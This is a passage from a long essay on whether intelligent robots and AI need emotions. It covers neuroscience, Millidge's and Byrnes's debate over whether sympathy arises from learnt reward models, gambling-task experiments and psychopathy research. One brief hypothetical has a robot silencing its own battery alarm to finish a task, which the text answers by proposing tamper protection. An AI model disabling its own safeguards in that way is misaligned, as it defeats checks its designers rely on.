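Arbib and Fellous acknowledge that by committing itself quickly, an agent may rule out the best strategy, sometimes with disastrous results. If a rockfall has blocked the way home, the third robot may not find out until it gets there. Arbib and Fellous want designers to balance quick commitment against slower checks, and they liken emotion to the interaction between the two. On this view, emotion can lead a person to act rashly, because the urge to commit overwhelms careful thought, or to worry until the chance to act has gone. The robot that spent 40 minutes comparing plans likewise delayed too long.

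Arbib and Fellous also distinguish two senses in which a robot might have emotion. It might express emotion to communicate, as Kismet did with its face, gaze and voice, or it might use emotion to organise its own behaviour by selecting actions, directing attention and guiding learning. The robot on the planet doesn't need a face, but an internal urgency level could save it. The argument that intelligence needs emotion concerns only the second sense.

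Arbib and Fellous don't expect a robot's emotions to match a person's. Animals have to feed, fight, flee and reproduce, but most robots will have a reliable power supply and be built in factories, so their modes of behavior will depend mainly on their tasks. Arbib and Fellous leave open whether autonomous robots would need emotions at all.

### Emotion in every part of the system

*Do intelligent robots need emotion?* (Bownds, 2017) quotes long passages from an essay that the neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa wrote for *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. Pessoa takes the need for emotion as settled and argues that designers must integrate emotion and motivation with every component that processes information. He thinks it is a mistake to build a machine that perceives and plans and then add an alarm or a set of urgency levels.

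Pessoa contrasts two architectures. In one, separate cognitive and emotional modules exchange signals, and the cognitive module suppresses the emotional one when necessary. In the other, cognition and emotion are not separated. What matters to the agent influences its perception, planning and action, and these in turn influence how it values things. Pessoa thinks intelligent robots need the second design.

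With separate modules, the robot might compute an alarm level of 0.8 and send it to the planner. The planner would favour shorter routes, but the robot would keep using its camera to search for interesting rocks. In an integrated robot, the failing battery would also make the vision system pick out smooth ground and sunny slopes. If the robot had a small solar panel, seeing a sunny slope would make the battery problem less urgent, which would change the plan again. Pessoa accepts that emotion, like attention, resembles a biasing mechanism, but finds that description too limited because emotion does more than boost a particular input, plan or action.

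Arbib and Fellous describe a somewhat similar mechanism in the brain. A few small regions release chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin across much of the brain, where they change how individual nerve cells respond. Engineers might imitate this by sending the whole robot a signal that affects each component differently.

Pessoa's evidence comes from the anatomy and workings of the brain. In *Précis on The Cognitive-Emotional Brain*, a summary of a 2013 book, Pessoa proposes that the amygdala, often called the brain's fear centre, has functions beyond emotion as traditionally understood. The brain also has a limited capacity for emotional information, so processing it depends on attention. Emotion and cognition interact in several ways in the prefrontal cortex, a region important for planning. Pessoa told the podcast Brain Inspired that the brain is too extensively connected to have clear-cut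 boundaries. Arbib and Fellous report that the amygdala and the prefrontal cortex send signals to each other and that no central system computes emotion. Damage to parts of the prefrontal cortex can impair decisions, as it did in Antonio Damasio's patients.

This is good evidence about brains but weaker evidence about machines. Evolution built new abilities out of circuits that served older needs, so it might have entangled emotion and reasoning even if intelligence didn't require it. Pessoa's claims are also often about human-like intelligence. *Modeling emotion for human-like behavior in future intelligent robots*, a 2020 paper he co-wrote, calls closer integration critical for human-like behaviour, which a human-level machine might not need. In *Robot cognition requires machines that both think and feel*, a 2018 *Aeon* essay, he doubts that true intelligence can exist without emotion,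 but by true intelligence he means "the sort of smarts that we humans recognise as such", not skill at chess or Go. Like Maudlin's objection, this standard includes some human-likeness in the definition of intelligence.

Trained machines may become integrated without anyone intending it. Engineers who write a robot's software by hand tend to divide it into modules. But neural network developers usually don't set aside one part for deciding what matters, and training may spread that job across the whole network. Only experiments can show whether language models reorganise their processing as an emotional brain does.

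### Urgency without feeling urgent

Sloman predicted that robots would have emotions, but he does not think intelligence requires them. In a later talk he blamed the belief that it does on wishful thinking and poor analysis of affective states, which include moods and desires as well as emotions. This is consistent with the 1981 argument. A road network that lets thousands of people travel at once will sometimes have traffic jams, but the jams don't help anyone travel. Similarly, a robot with many motives may be bound to get distracted by rocks, even though the distraction doesn't help it.

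Pessoa's *Aeon* essay gives an example in which emotion seems useful. A car breaks down in the desert during the hottest hours of the day. The driver needs a quick fix to reach the next town, and an android under no stress might spend too long looking for a perfect repair. *Getting Emotional*, a post on the blog Conscious Entities, replies that someone could appreciate the urgency calmly, and that panic might get in the way of finding or carrying out a fix.

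The robot example supports the blogger, because the robot can work out how urgent its situation is by subtraction alone. It has 55% of its charge left, needs 25% for the drive and is losing one percentage point a minute, so it has 30 minutes to spare. Finishing the core would take another 50 minutes, so the robot gives it up. But it can photograph the cliff in ten minutes, send its data in five and still arrive with 15%. A robot whose alarm just sent it straight home would lose the photographs.

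The robot would still need an interrupt, because something has to prompt it to do the subtraction after ten minutes instead of after an hour. The subtraction was also easy. If the robot had to account for a damaged wheel and an approaching storm, working out an exact answer might take longer than the time available, and a rough bias towards safety might serve it better. The blogger's claim that rational problem-solving "is surely always best" overlooks the time it takes. Even so, the bias could be a number in a program, without any feeling of urgency.

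The blogger also asks whether an agent needs emotions to supply its motives, since reason alone can't supply them. The blogger suggests that a few simple drives would be enough, because an agent that wants to survive already has reasons to look for food and shelter. A commenter called Sergio replied that an agent must not be able to alter its basic motives easily, or it might neutralise them. The robot might, for example, silence its battery alarm to finish the core. That is a good reason to protect the alarm from tampering, but engineers could do so without making it an emotion.

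Luc Caspar's doctoral research allows a rough comparison between emotional and ordinary designs. Caspar gave virtual agents a foraging task and measured how many survived. One architecture, which copied circuits at the base of the forebrain, kept more agents alive than other emotional designs did. A larger version added models of the brain's reward and decision systems, and its agents survived about as well as agents that used advantage actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning method. That method doesn't copy the brain's emotion circuits, but its "critic" component learns to estimate how well things are likely to go, so both designs had some way of valuing situations.

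### Curiosity, jealousy, grief and guilt

An intelligent agent in a changing world seems to need priorities, a way to interrupt what it is doing, and a way to evaluate what it encounters. If those count as emotions, every such agent has emotions. But this doesn't show that general intelligence needs emotions like ours, because mechanisms quite unlike human fear can perform all of these functions.

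The argument may extend to something like curiosity. Arbib and Fellous cite Andrew Ortony and colleagues, who say that an agent facing unforeseen tasks needs curiosity and expectations. The robot does need some tendency to investigate. It could get this by estimating the value of information, as the paperclip machine did with Rosa's temper, although a built-in preference for novelty might be quicker.

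It is much harder to show that any intelligent agent needs jealousy. If two robots had to share one charging station, each would need to know when its turn was at risk, but a timetable could meet that need without either robot resenting the other.

The Conscious Entities blogger could not see how grief is useful. One commenter suggested that grief is an urge to do something about a situation that a person knows is beyond repair. The commenter added that a robot nurse might benefit from being slow to give up on a critically ill patient, but that there would be no reason to make its grief last for weeks or months, as human grief often does.

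However, grief could arise without being useful if it is a by-product of the kind Sloman described. Sloman, Luc Beaudoin and their colleague Wright analysed grief by asking what sort of information-processing system could have it. According to *More about the significance of mental perturbance*, a post in Beaudoin's newsletter, they showed how closely such a mind must combine thought, feeling and motivation. Suppose a landslide destroys the second robot, and the survivor has hundreds of plans and habits that involve its companion. It can delete them in a second if it keeps them in a list, but if it learned them through long practice and can't look them up, they might keep starting up and failing for weeks. Whether a machine could have something like grief may therefore depend more on how it stores what it has learned than on how intelligent it is.

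Guilt has even less to do with limited time. If the robot took its companion's turn at the charging station, an alarm could draw its attention to the broken agreement. But to feel guilt as a person would over Rosa, it would have to mind breaking the agreement for its own sake. Whether it does depends on what it values, and the argument from control requires only that it value something.

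## Whether sympathy would arise without being designed

Designers who want a robot to care about its companion could try to build in that concern. They might not have to if a machine that learns what is good and bad for itself comes to care about others as a side effect.

Beren Millidge, in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), argues that sympathy could well arise without being designed, though he labels the essay "pretty speculative". Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues to AI safety, disagrees in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024). Both use "empathy" to mean sympathy. They agree that a machine with a good enough model of the world could simulate what people feel, because doing so improves its predictions, but they disagree about whether it would care about those people.

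### How caring could spill over

Suppose a girl burns her hand on a stove. Her brain has a few built-in signals for good and bad, such as pain and the taste of food, but its model of the world can represent endless situations. She can't try them all, so her brain learns from past situations to predict how rewarding a new one will be. Planning requires these predictions because it involves judging situations that haven't happened yet.

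Millidge then argues that an efficient brain represents "I burn my hand" and "my brother burns his" in much the same way, because learning them as unrelated concepts would take at least twice the storage and twice the data. When the girl sees her brother reach for the stove, the predictor that learned from her own burn therefore gives his a bad score too, and she wants to stop him. Her sympathy would come from a mistake in generalising from built-in rewards that could be entirely selfish.

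This argument applies to machines that learn what is worthwhile from a limited number of rewards, and Millidge thinks such learning may be the natural route to general AI. He accepts that an agent like the paperclip machine, which can score any outcome without guessing from experience, would feel nothing for people.

### Tofu and feta

Byrnes replies with an analogy. Tofu and feta look alike and people eat both with a fork, but loving tofu doesn't make an adult like feta. A child who knows only tofu might expect to enjoy feta, but only until the first bite or until someone explains that it is a different food.

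Watching a friend called Ahmed eat tofu resembles eating it, but the watcher tastes nothing, stays hungry and has no reason to chew. A brain has to represent these differences to make good predictions, so its reward predictor can use them too. Ahmed's meal doesn't feed the watcher, so any reward the watcher's brain predicted doesn't arrive, and learning corrects the prediction. Byrnes allows that a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, but he doesn't think the effect would last even five minutes.

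### A worked example with hugs

A predictor with only two features is enough to show both arguments. "Hug" is 1 when somebody gets a hug and 0 otherwise. "Me" is 1 when the situation involves the learner and 0 when it involves someone else. Each feature has a weight, and the predictor adds them up:

predicted reward = (weight on "hug" × hug) + (weight on "me" × me)

The baby gets a hug, which brings a reward of 1. The features "hug" and "me" were both 1, so their weights must add up to 1. Many pairs do, including 1 and 0, but a common rule in machine learning is to prefer the weights with the smallest sum of squares, which are 0.5 and 0.5. The baby then sees another child about to get a hug. "Hug" is 1 and "me" is 0, so the baby predicts a reward of 0.5 through the spillover Millidge describes, half the reward predicted for its own hug.

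But watching the hug brings the baby no reward, so the weight on "hug" must be 0, and the weight on "me" must be 1 to account for the baby's own hug. This single observation removes the sympathy, because the baby now assigns no value to another child's hug.

The sympathy will last only if something blocks or counteracts that correction. The table gives three ways this could happen, after the two steps above.

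| What happens to the learner | Weight on "hug" | Weight on "me" | Predicted value of another's hug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own hug brings a reward of 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It then watches a hug and gets nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| It watches a hug with its learning switched off | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It watches a hug and gets a reward of 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| It gets nothing from watching a hug, and nothing when it is alone without one | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

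In the last row, no pair of weights fits all three of the learner's experiences. The closest fit gives each feature a weight of one third, so some sympathy remains, but only because the predictor is too simple. A third feature, which is 1 only when the learner itself gets a hug, would let the predictor fit all three experiences and bring the sympathy back to zero. Millidge suggests that larger models may have more sympathy, but he notes that they might also make finer distinctions, and in this example a finer distinction removes the sympathy.

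### What might keep sympathy going

Byrnes first raised the objection in the comments under Millidge's essay, using chocolate instead of tofu. Millidge answered that people do lose some sympathy with repeated exposure. He suggested that where they keep it, the brain may check whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and then issue a real reward or punishment. He thereby concedes a good deal, since sympathy would then last because of an extra mechanism. His remaining claim is that spillover gives evolution, or an engineer, something to build on.

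Perhaps a learner benefits from other people's welfare. In *I expected quite different argument for empathy*, a comment thread under Byrnes's essay, one reader points out that the young of a very social species depend on others, so a companion's well-being may predict their own. This is the learner in the table that gets 0.3 from watching. Byrnes replies that people drop habits that no longer serve them. He didn't drive as a child, because it was illegal and dangerous, but he started without a second thought once he was old enough. Kindness based on self-interest should end just as easily when it stops being useful.

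Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, thinks that people turn some generally useful rules into moral principles, which they then follow even when breaking them would benefit them. Byrnes answers that using a bookmark is also generally useful, yet nobody thinks it wrong not to use one. He suspects that an innate drive to follow social norms explains why people treat some useful rules as moral and not others.

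Sympathy might also arise from simulation itself, because imagining someone's pain to predict what they will do might hurt a little. Byrnes argues, however, that the brain carries a feeling over only when the reason for it carries over too. A person who hates being punched because it hurts can tell that a punch to Ahmed won't hurt them. People can also simulate someone's distress accurately and enjoy it. One reader described chuckling at an opponent's imagined dismay after a late comeback in a strategy game.

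People do still wince when they see someone take a punch to the stomach. Byrnes's explanation is that tensing for no reason does almost no harm, while failing to tense can cause serious injury, so a brain might accept 50 false alarms for one useful flinch and correct them only weakly. Giving up food or safety for someone else is much more harmful to the one who does it, so the pressure to unlearn it would be stronger. A machine might therefore keep something like a wince but be unwilling to make any sacrifice.

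Spillover could also produce the wrong motive. One commenter on Millidge's essay suggested that a machine with a good model of a chocolate lover might start to want chocolate for itself, rather than for the person. If chocolate were scarce, the two would compete for it.

### What the animal studies found

Millidge predicts that sympathy should be stronger towards similar beings and that essentially all mammals should have some. To support the first prediction, he points to research on how people respond to other species. In *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*, Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019) showed about 3,500 people pairs of photographs of organisms from 52 species. Some participants chose the organism whose feelings they thought they could understand better, and others chose the one whose life they would spare. Empathy and compassion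 scores both fell as the species became more distantly related to humans, then levelled off at roughly 600 million years of separate evolution.

The question about understanding feelings measures something closer to empathetic simulation than to sympathy. The question about sparing a life is a better test of sympathy, and its answers were less strongly linked to relatedness. The tick scored far lower than its relatives and the oak far higher, though presumably few people think they know how an oak feels. The overall pattern fits Millidge's theory, but it would also fit an evolved drive that responds to faces and voices. Ragusa (2025), in *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species*, attributes the pattern to recognisable signals of emotion, bonding hormones and culture, and adds that people often feel more compassion for octopuses or bees after learning about them.

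Similarity explains less among mice. Langford, Crager and colleagues (2006) found that mice became more sensitive to pain when a cagemate was in pain, but not when a stranger was. Jeffrey Mogil, one of the researchers, said in a radio report carried by Michigan Public (2006) that the mice had to share a cage for two to three weeks first. An unfamiliar mouse has much the same body as a cagemate, so the difference came from familiarity.

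Rats tend to avoid shocking other rats, but the effect is weaker than Millidge's claim that they will not pull a lever for food if doing so shocks another rat. In *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats* (Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues, 2020), rats chose between two levers that each delivered one sugar pellet. Once a rat showed a preference, its preferred lever also began to shock a neighbouring rat. As a group, the rats then used that lever less, whether or not they knew the neighbour, but only 9 of the 24 switched by a statistically significant amount. Rats would accept one pellet instead of two to spare the neighbour, but not one instead of three.

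In a 2018 experiment reported in *Rat behavior and dopamine release are modulated by conspecific distress*, rats pressed a lever less often when a sound signalled a shock to another rat, and even less often when it signalled a shock to themselves. They could clearly tell the two apart, as Byrnes would expect, but the other rat's shock still affected their behavior.

Some of the rat evidence favours Millidge. Rats that had felt shocks avoided harming others more strongly than rats that had not, as expected if the aversion starts from their own pain. Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues also reduced the aversion by deactivating a brain region where some neurons respond both to a rat's own pain and to another's distress. But Byrnes accepts that such overlap exists and denies only that it can motivate an animal for long.

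How long the aversion lasts is therefore more informative. The rats that switched did so mostly in the first session with shocks, and their choices changed little over the next two days. They still pressed the harmful lever sometimes, and each session began with two forced presses, so they could learn that the shock never reached them. Simple spillover should have faded. Something else seems to have sustained the aversion, though three days is a short test, and that mechanism might be quite basic. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes suggests that rats might help others just because they find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding. An inborn dislike of distressed squeaks could work the same way.

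Millidge mentions elephants and dolphins that tend the sick and apes that comfort the losers of fights. These are all social animals, so evolution could have favoured a special drive for sympathy in them. Solitary mammals would be a better test, because they have the same basic brain design but less use for sympathy. A reader in the comment thread claims, without citing a study, that territorial mammals show no general empathy. If that is right, the brain design isn't enough by itself to produce sympathy.

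### A drive that rewards sympathy

Byrnes (2025), in *Social drives 1*, attributes human sympathy to an innate drive he calls "Sympathy Reward". The brain produces reward when a friend seems happy, much as it does when a hungry animal eats, and the opposite when a friend seems to suffer. In the hug example, watching a friend's hug would then be rewarding, so learning would preserve the sympathy.

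Such a drive has to recognise a friend's suffering, but each brain learns the concepts of friends and suffering for itself, so genes can't contain them. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* proposes a way round this. Faces, voices and footsteps switch on an inborn signal that means roughly "I am thinking of another person". For a fraction of a second, this signal turns attention away from the observer's own bodily sensations, so any feeling the brain represents then probably belongs to the other person. A predictor trained on the observer's own pleasure and pain reads that feeling. The predictor doesn't learn during this time, so the mismatch with the observer's own state doesn't correct it. Inborn circuits then turn the reading into reward or punishment.

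The circuits' response also depends on whether the other person seems like a friend or an enemy. An enemy's suffering feels good, which would explain why people gloat. Spillover alone wouldn't produce this, because it would make anyone's pain unpleasant to think about.

Byrnes uses spiders to explain why people worry about friends they can't see. Someone who sees a big spider and shuts their eyes doesn't calm down. If the brain sent punishment only while a spider was visible, people would soon learn to shut their eyes whenever they saw one. He concludes that the reward system itself must generalise, so that it keeps sending punishment as long as the person believes a spider is near. In the same way, it can respond to the belief that a friend who is out of sight is in trouble.

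The drive doesn't always make people kind. Because a friend's suffering is unpleasant, people can get relief by looking away as well as by helping. They can also persuade themselves that the sufferer is unimportant, or an enemy.

Byrnes is much less confident about this circuit than about the general picture of learning and innate drives. He can only guess where in the brain the "another person" signal is. When a reader of *Social drives 1* proposed experiments on facial muscles and stage fright, he replied that he could easily explain the results whichever way they came out, which makes the theory hard to test. The May 2026 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* still has "a sketch" in its title. His case against spillover doesn't depend on this theory, because even if he is wrong about the circuit, something has to keep sympathy from being unlearned.

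### An AI trained on human text

Millidge is cautiously hopeful about AI trained on human writing because it should come to understand human experience well, which could bring its representation of people close to its representation of itself. But it would run in data centres, could copy itself, and would have no small, vulnerable body. He thinks much depends on how its training data portray AI and on whether it comes to see itself as similar to people. One commenter worried that without pain or hunger in common, an AI would do better to model humans and itself separately, leaving no overlap from which sympathy could arise.

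Spillover also has to start from something that goes well or badly for the system itself. In pretraining, a language model only predicts text and is never hugged or burned itself. Reinforcement learning gives it successes and failures, but unusual ones, such as passing or failing software tests. If Millidge is right, a model that has learned to pass these tests might be more troubled by a colleague's failing program than by a colleague's burnt hand.

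On Byrnes's view, even that concern would fade if training included enough cases in which other people's failures did not harm the model. But his argument is about brains, whose desires keep updating throughout life. Developers usually stop changing a model's weights before they release it, so any sympathy that survived training could remain, as it did for the learner in the table whose learning was switched off.

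A language model could also acquire sympathetic behaviour by imitation, which neither argument covers. It has learned from a vast number of passages in which people respond to each other's troubles, and it can reproduce those responses without having had troubles itself. But if later training rewards only finished tasks, that training may weaken the responses wherever they interfere with completing a task.

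## Evidence from people whose emotions are impaired

People with impaired emotions are the nearest thing to a general intelligence that lacks some human emotions. Some people lose some of their emotions when a stroke or an operation damages the brain. Others, whom psychologists call psychopathic, feel unusually little guilt or sympathy without any such injury. If intelligence needs the missing emotions, both groups should think and make decisions less well than comparable people who have them.

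### Good test scores and bad decisions

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex is a region low behind the forehead, near the brain's midline. Patients with damage there can keep average intelligence and memory but be unable to make sensible decisions in daily life, according to *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease* (Sun, Ueno and Narumoto, 2022). They tend to choose what is attractive now and neglect later consequences. For example, a patient might explain clearly why a business partner is dishonest and then invest with him anyway.

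An IQ test can miss this problem, but an AI that chose as these patients do could hardly do the full range of a capable person's work. Antonio Damasio explained their trouble with the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means "of the body"). When a person considers an option like one that went badly before, part of the old bodily reaction, perhaps a tight stomach or a faster heartbeat, comes back and marks the option as bad. *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) compares a negative marker to an alarm bell and a positive one to a beacon, and holds that either can work without the person noticing. The damaged region normally helps to connect the memory with the reaction, so a patient can describe the option accurately but gets no warning.

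The reaction does not always have to pass through the body, because Sun and colleagues describe a second route, the "as-if body loop", in which the brain recreates the bodily state internally. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) rejects the bodily route altogether. That review calls the hypothesis a weakened version of William James's theory and cites extensive evidence that bodily responses play no important part in producing emotions. The dispute matters less for machines than for neuroscience, because a robot could store an evaluation of each option and retrieve it when the option came up again, without any bodily reaction.

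### Four decks of cards

Damasio's group at the University of Iowa designed a card game, the Iowa Gambling Task, to reproduce the patients' trouble in a laboratory. A player starts with a loan of $2,000 in play money and turns over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card pays something, and some also carry a penalty, but the player doesn't know which ones do or how long the game will last.

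| Deck | Payment per card | Penalties in the first ten cards | Net result of those ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | Loses $250 |
| B | $100 | One, of $1,250 | Loses $250 |
| C | $50 | Five, of $50 each | Gains $250 |
| D | $50 | One, of $250 | Gains $250 |

Healthy players usually began with the decks with larger rewards, A and B, and gradually moved to C and D. Patients with ventromedial damage kept returning to A and B.

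In a 1997 experiment, Bechara and colleagues also measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. Everyone reacted after winning or losing. Healthy players soon also began to react in the five seconds before they took a card from a risky deck, but the patients never did.

The researchers interrupted the game to ask what the players knew. On average, healthy players had a hunch about the decks by the 50th card, and by about the 80th they could say with confidence which decks were good. Their skin reactions and their preference for the good decks began before the hunch. Some healthy players chose well without ever working out which decks were good, while several patients worked it out and still chose badly.

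This last result matters most for the necessity claim because it suggests that knowledge alone may not produce a good decision, and that something has to turn the knowledge into action. Language-model agents can have a similar fault. Okcu and colleagues found that models represented a grid world more reliably than they moved through it.

### What the players knew

The experiment seemed to show that the body warns people before they know why. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that players had known more than the researchers' open-ended questions revealed. They asked one group of 20 healthy players the original questions, and had another group of 20 rate each deck, give reasons and estimate its average result. The more probing questions showed that most players knew a good deal about the decks early in the game. They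 reported the better strategy more reliably than they followed it. If players know which decks are good, they can choose well without unconscious signals.

Maia and McClelland tested no patients and took no skin measurements. Bechara and colleagues replied that their hypothesis concerns whether an emotional signal is present, whether or not the knowledge is conscious. They also asked why patients who knew about the decks had no skin reactions, if that knowledge causes the reactions. This answers the objection about knowledge well, but the patients' choices might have another cause.

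Deck B pays $100 eight times before its first penalty. A player who has learned to prefer it must then learn to avoid it, and some patients with ventromedial damage find it hard to abandon a choice that used to pay. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* (2023) gives this difficulty as a possible explanation for their poor play.

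Bechara and colleagues point out that many such patients excel at a card-sorting test that also requires dropping an old rule. In the gambling task, the patients leave a bad deck after a loss, but they return to it sooner and more often than healthy players. One analysis of their choices found that the latest result influenced them more than the whole record did. A player who judges deck B by its latest card will think it is a good deck nine times out of ten.

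Bechara and colleagues add that changing course requires a "stop" signal, which they regard as emotional. This makes their hypothesis hard to test, because almost any failure to stop would count as a failure of emotion. They also accept that damage to a different part of the prefrontal cortex can lower scores by impairing working memory, so a low score alone doesn't show that emotion is the problem.

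### Do healthy players look ahead?

The design has a further flaw. Decks B and D each have one penalty in ten cards, so a player who dislikes frequent losses will favour both, even though B loses money in the long run. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* (Chiu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports that healthy players who got the original questions took an average of 27 cards from deck B and 28 from deck D, but only 14 from deck A. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, a review by Latibeaudiere, Butler and Owens (2025), cites an earlier survey in which 13 of 17 studies found that players chose B as often as D.

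Players like deck C despite its five penalties, which seems to make it an exception, but a $50 penalty on a card that pays $50 leaves the player even, so it hardly feels like a loss. In *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*, Chiu and Lin (2007) changed the amounts so that C's penalties became net losses while its ten-card total stayed the same. The 48 students who played this version twice took C about as often as A, and preferred B and D in both games. The decks' long-run results had no significant effect on their choices.

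If people with intact emotions are drawn to a losing deck, then intact emotions don't reliably steer people towards long-term gain, and the difference between patients and healthy players is harder to interpret. *Twenty Years After the Iowa Gambling Task* (Chiu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) still listed two open questions: whether players are guided mainly by long-run value or by how often they lose, and which kinds of brain damage the task detects.

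A very simple program could play this game well by taking ten cards from each deck, averaging the results for each, and then drawing only from the decks with the highest averages. After eight cards from each deck, the averages would be misleading, at $100 a card for B, $50 for D, about $31 for C and about $19 for A. After ten, A and B would average a loss of $25 a card, and C and D a gain of $25. The program would have broken even by then, and would earn about $1,500 on average from C and D with its last 60 cards. At the same average gains and losses, healthy players would earn about $430 if they took about 59 of their 100 cards from the good decks, as those given the original questions did.

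The program has no gut feelings, but each average functions partly as a marker, because it attaches a value to a deck and that value determines the choice. The game therefore supports the idea that an agent needs evaluations that affect what it does, but it gives much less reason to think those evaluations must be like human emotions. Real life is harder than the game, though, because nobody can try ten business partners ten times each and compare the averages. Bechara and colleagues stress that the hypothesis didn't originate with the card game and that their main evidence came from patients whose emotional reactions were impaired but whose intellect was largely intact.

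### When less emotion pays

Emotional impairment can also improve decisions. *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion* (Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) describes a patient of Damasio's who drove across an icy patch of road. Other drivers panicked, braked and skidded, but the patient stayed calm, remembered not to brake and drove on safely.

To test whether a lack of fear could help with money too, Shiv and colleagues gave each participant $20 and 20 chances to invest a dollar. Participants could keep the dollar or hand it over for a coin toss that returned nothing on heads and $2.50 on tails. A dollar invested was therefore worth $1.25 on average, and someone who invested every time had only about a 13% chance of ending with less than $20.

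Fifteen of the participants had damage in regions involved in emotion: the amygdala, the orbitofrontal cortex (which overlaps with the ventromedial region) or the areas that register bodily sensations. Another seven had damage elsewhere in the prefrontal cortex, and 19 had no brain damage. The patients' average IQ scores were slightly above 100.

| Group | Rounds invested | Invested after a loss | Average final sum |
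|---|---|---|---|
| Damage in emotion-related regions | 83.7% | 85.2% | $25.70 |
| Damage elsewhere | 60.7% | 37.1% | $20.07 |
| No brain damage | 57.6% | 40.5% | $22.80 |

All three groups invested often at first. Two became more cautious as the game went on, especially after losing, even though losing one toss doesn't affect the next. The patients with damage in emotion-related regions kept investing about as often as before.

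Luck seems to have exaggerated the difference in earnings. Given how often they invested, the emotionally impaired patients would have finished with about $24.20 on average and the participants without brain damage with about $22.90, a gap of $1.30 rather than the actual $2.90. The investment rates are therefore better evidence than the final sums.

The game also rewarded players for investing more, whatever their reasons. If tails had returned only $1.50, each investment would have lost 25 cents on average, and the group that invested most would have done worst. The same patients had done badly on the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game. Shiv and colleagues note that players had to discover the odds in the card game but knew them in the investment game, and suggest that emotion might help in the first case and hinder in the second.

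A machine that calculated the odds would invest in this game but would stop if the return fell to $1.50. Neither the patients' fearlessness nor other people's caution after a loss is a substitute for that calculation. So these patients show that losing an emotion can remove a bias, but they don't show how an unemotional machine would behave.

### Psychopathy and intelligence

Brain-damaged patients have lost some of their emotional reactions, but testing whether intelligence needs sympathy and guilt requires studying people who lack those emotions in particular. Psychopathy is a cluster of fairly stable traits that includes callousness, lack of remorse, impulsiveness and a tendency to manipulate people. The standard checklist also includes a lack of long-term plans. Psychopathy differs from antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis based mainly on behaviour, and many people with that diagnosis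 aren't psychopaths.

Researchers have found little evidence that psychopaths are especially intelligent, although the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley described them in 1941 as having "good intelligence" and films have since portrayed them as criminal masterminds. *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample* (Bate, Boduszek and colleagues, 2014) tested 50 university students with a psychopathy questionnaire and a set of visual puzzles that measures intelligence. The correlation with puzzle scores was 0.13 for callous and manipulative traits and −0.01 for impulsive, antisocial traits. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one.) Neither was statistically significant. But with only 50 people, a correlation would have to reach about 0.28 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest relationship.

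The students are also a weak test because it isn't clear how much emotion they lacked. Bate and colleagues measured their skin conductance as they looked at disturbing pictures, and found no overall relationship between psychopathic traits and the strength of the reaction. Studies of prisoners give clearer results. Other prisoners startle more easily when they look at pictures of assaults or threats, but those with strong psychopathic traits don't. Yet their facial expressions and descriptions of their feelings can seem normal.

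Larger reviews found that psychopathy is only weakly related to lower intelligence. *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, personality disorders, & conduct problems* (Sanchez de Ribera, Kavish and Boutwell, 2018) combined results from 27,094 participants and found a correlation of −0.07, so a person one standard deviation higher in psychopathy would score about one IQ point lower on average. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (2021) combined 152 results from 34,253 people and found nearly the same correlation, −0.075. Intelligence was negatively related to the impulsive and criminal side of psychopathy but unrelated to charm, grandiosity and manipulation.

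One part of the 2021 analysis, which pooled raw data on 966 people from seven studies, found a stronger correlation of −0.32, which would mean about four IQ points. The larger analysis is probably more reliable because it drew on far more studies, but given this disagreement, the relationship could be stronger than it suggests. Bate and colleagues also cite studies in which the emotional side of psychopathy, which includes callousness, was associated with lower intelligence scores and the interpersonal side with higher ones. These opposite effects could partly cancel out in a total psychopathy score.

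### What psychopaths are evidence for

In a talk to the AI research group EleutherAI, Byrnes used "high-functioning sociopaths" to argue that a machine with brain-like algorithms could lack any inborn motive for compassion or friendship. He thinks such a machine would be easier to build than a compassionate one, because designers would have to add the social drives and don't yet know how. He also notes that some people can plan and live independently with no cerebellum, or even with half of the cerebral cortex missing. But he still expects an intelligent machine to need some drives, including curiosity, and he thinks high-functioning sociopaths have social instincts of their own, very different from other people's.

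Millidge answers that psychopaths have other deficits too. If sympathy is a by-product of how brains learn what is rewarding, as his theory holds, a person without it should have broader problems with that learning. There is some evidence for this. *Psychopathy and Decision-Making* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) cites research in which highly psychopathic people had trouble changing a choice that was no longer rewarded, much like some patients with ventromedial damage.

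Yao and colleagues' own experiment gives Millidge less support. They tested 60 male prisoners in China and found no significant relationship between any psychopathic trait and either intelligence or performance on the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game. In a dice game with known odds, prisoners with stronger antisocial traits took more bad risks, but callousness had no significant effect. Earlier studies of the card game, which Yao and colleagues list, had conflicting results. Psychopathic offenders did worse than others in some, equally well in another, and better in one where the researchers had hinted that some decks were better.

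Byrnes and Millidge could both be right about psychopaths. A psychopath might lack sympathy because of a general fault in learning and still be intelligent enough to run a company. The necessity claim would then fail for sympathy, since this person would have general intelligence despite both the lack of sympathy and the fault that caused it. Millidge could still maintain that a machine whose learning worked properly would acquire sympathy.

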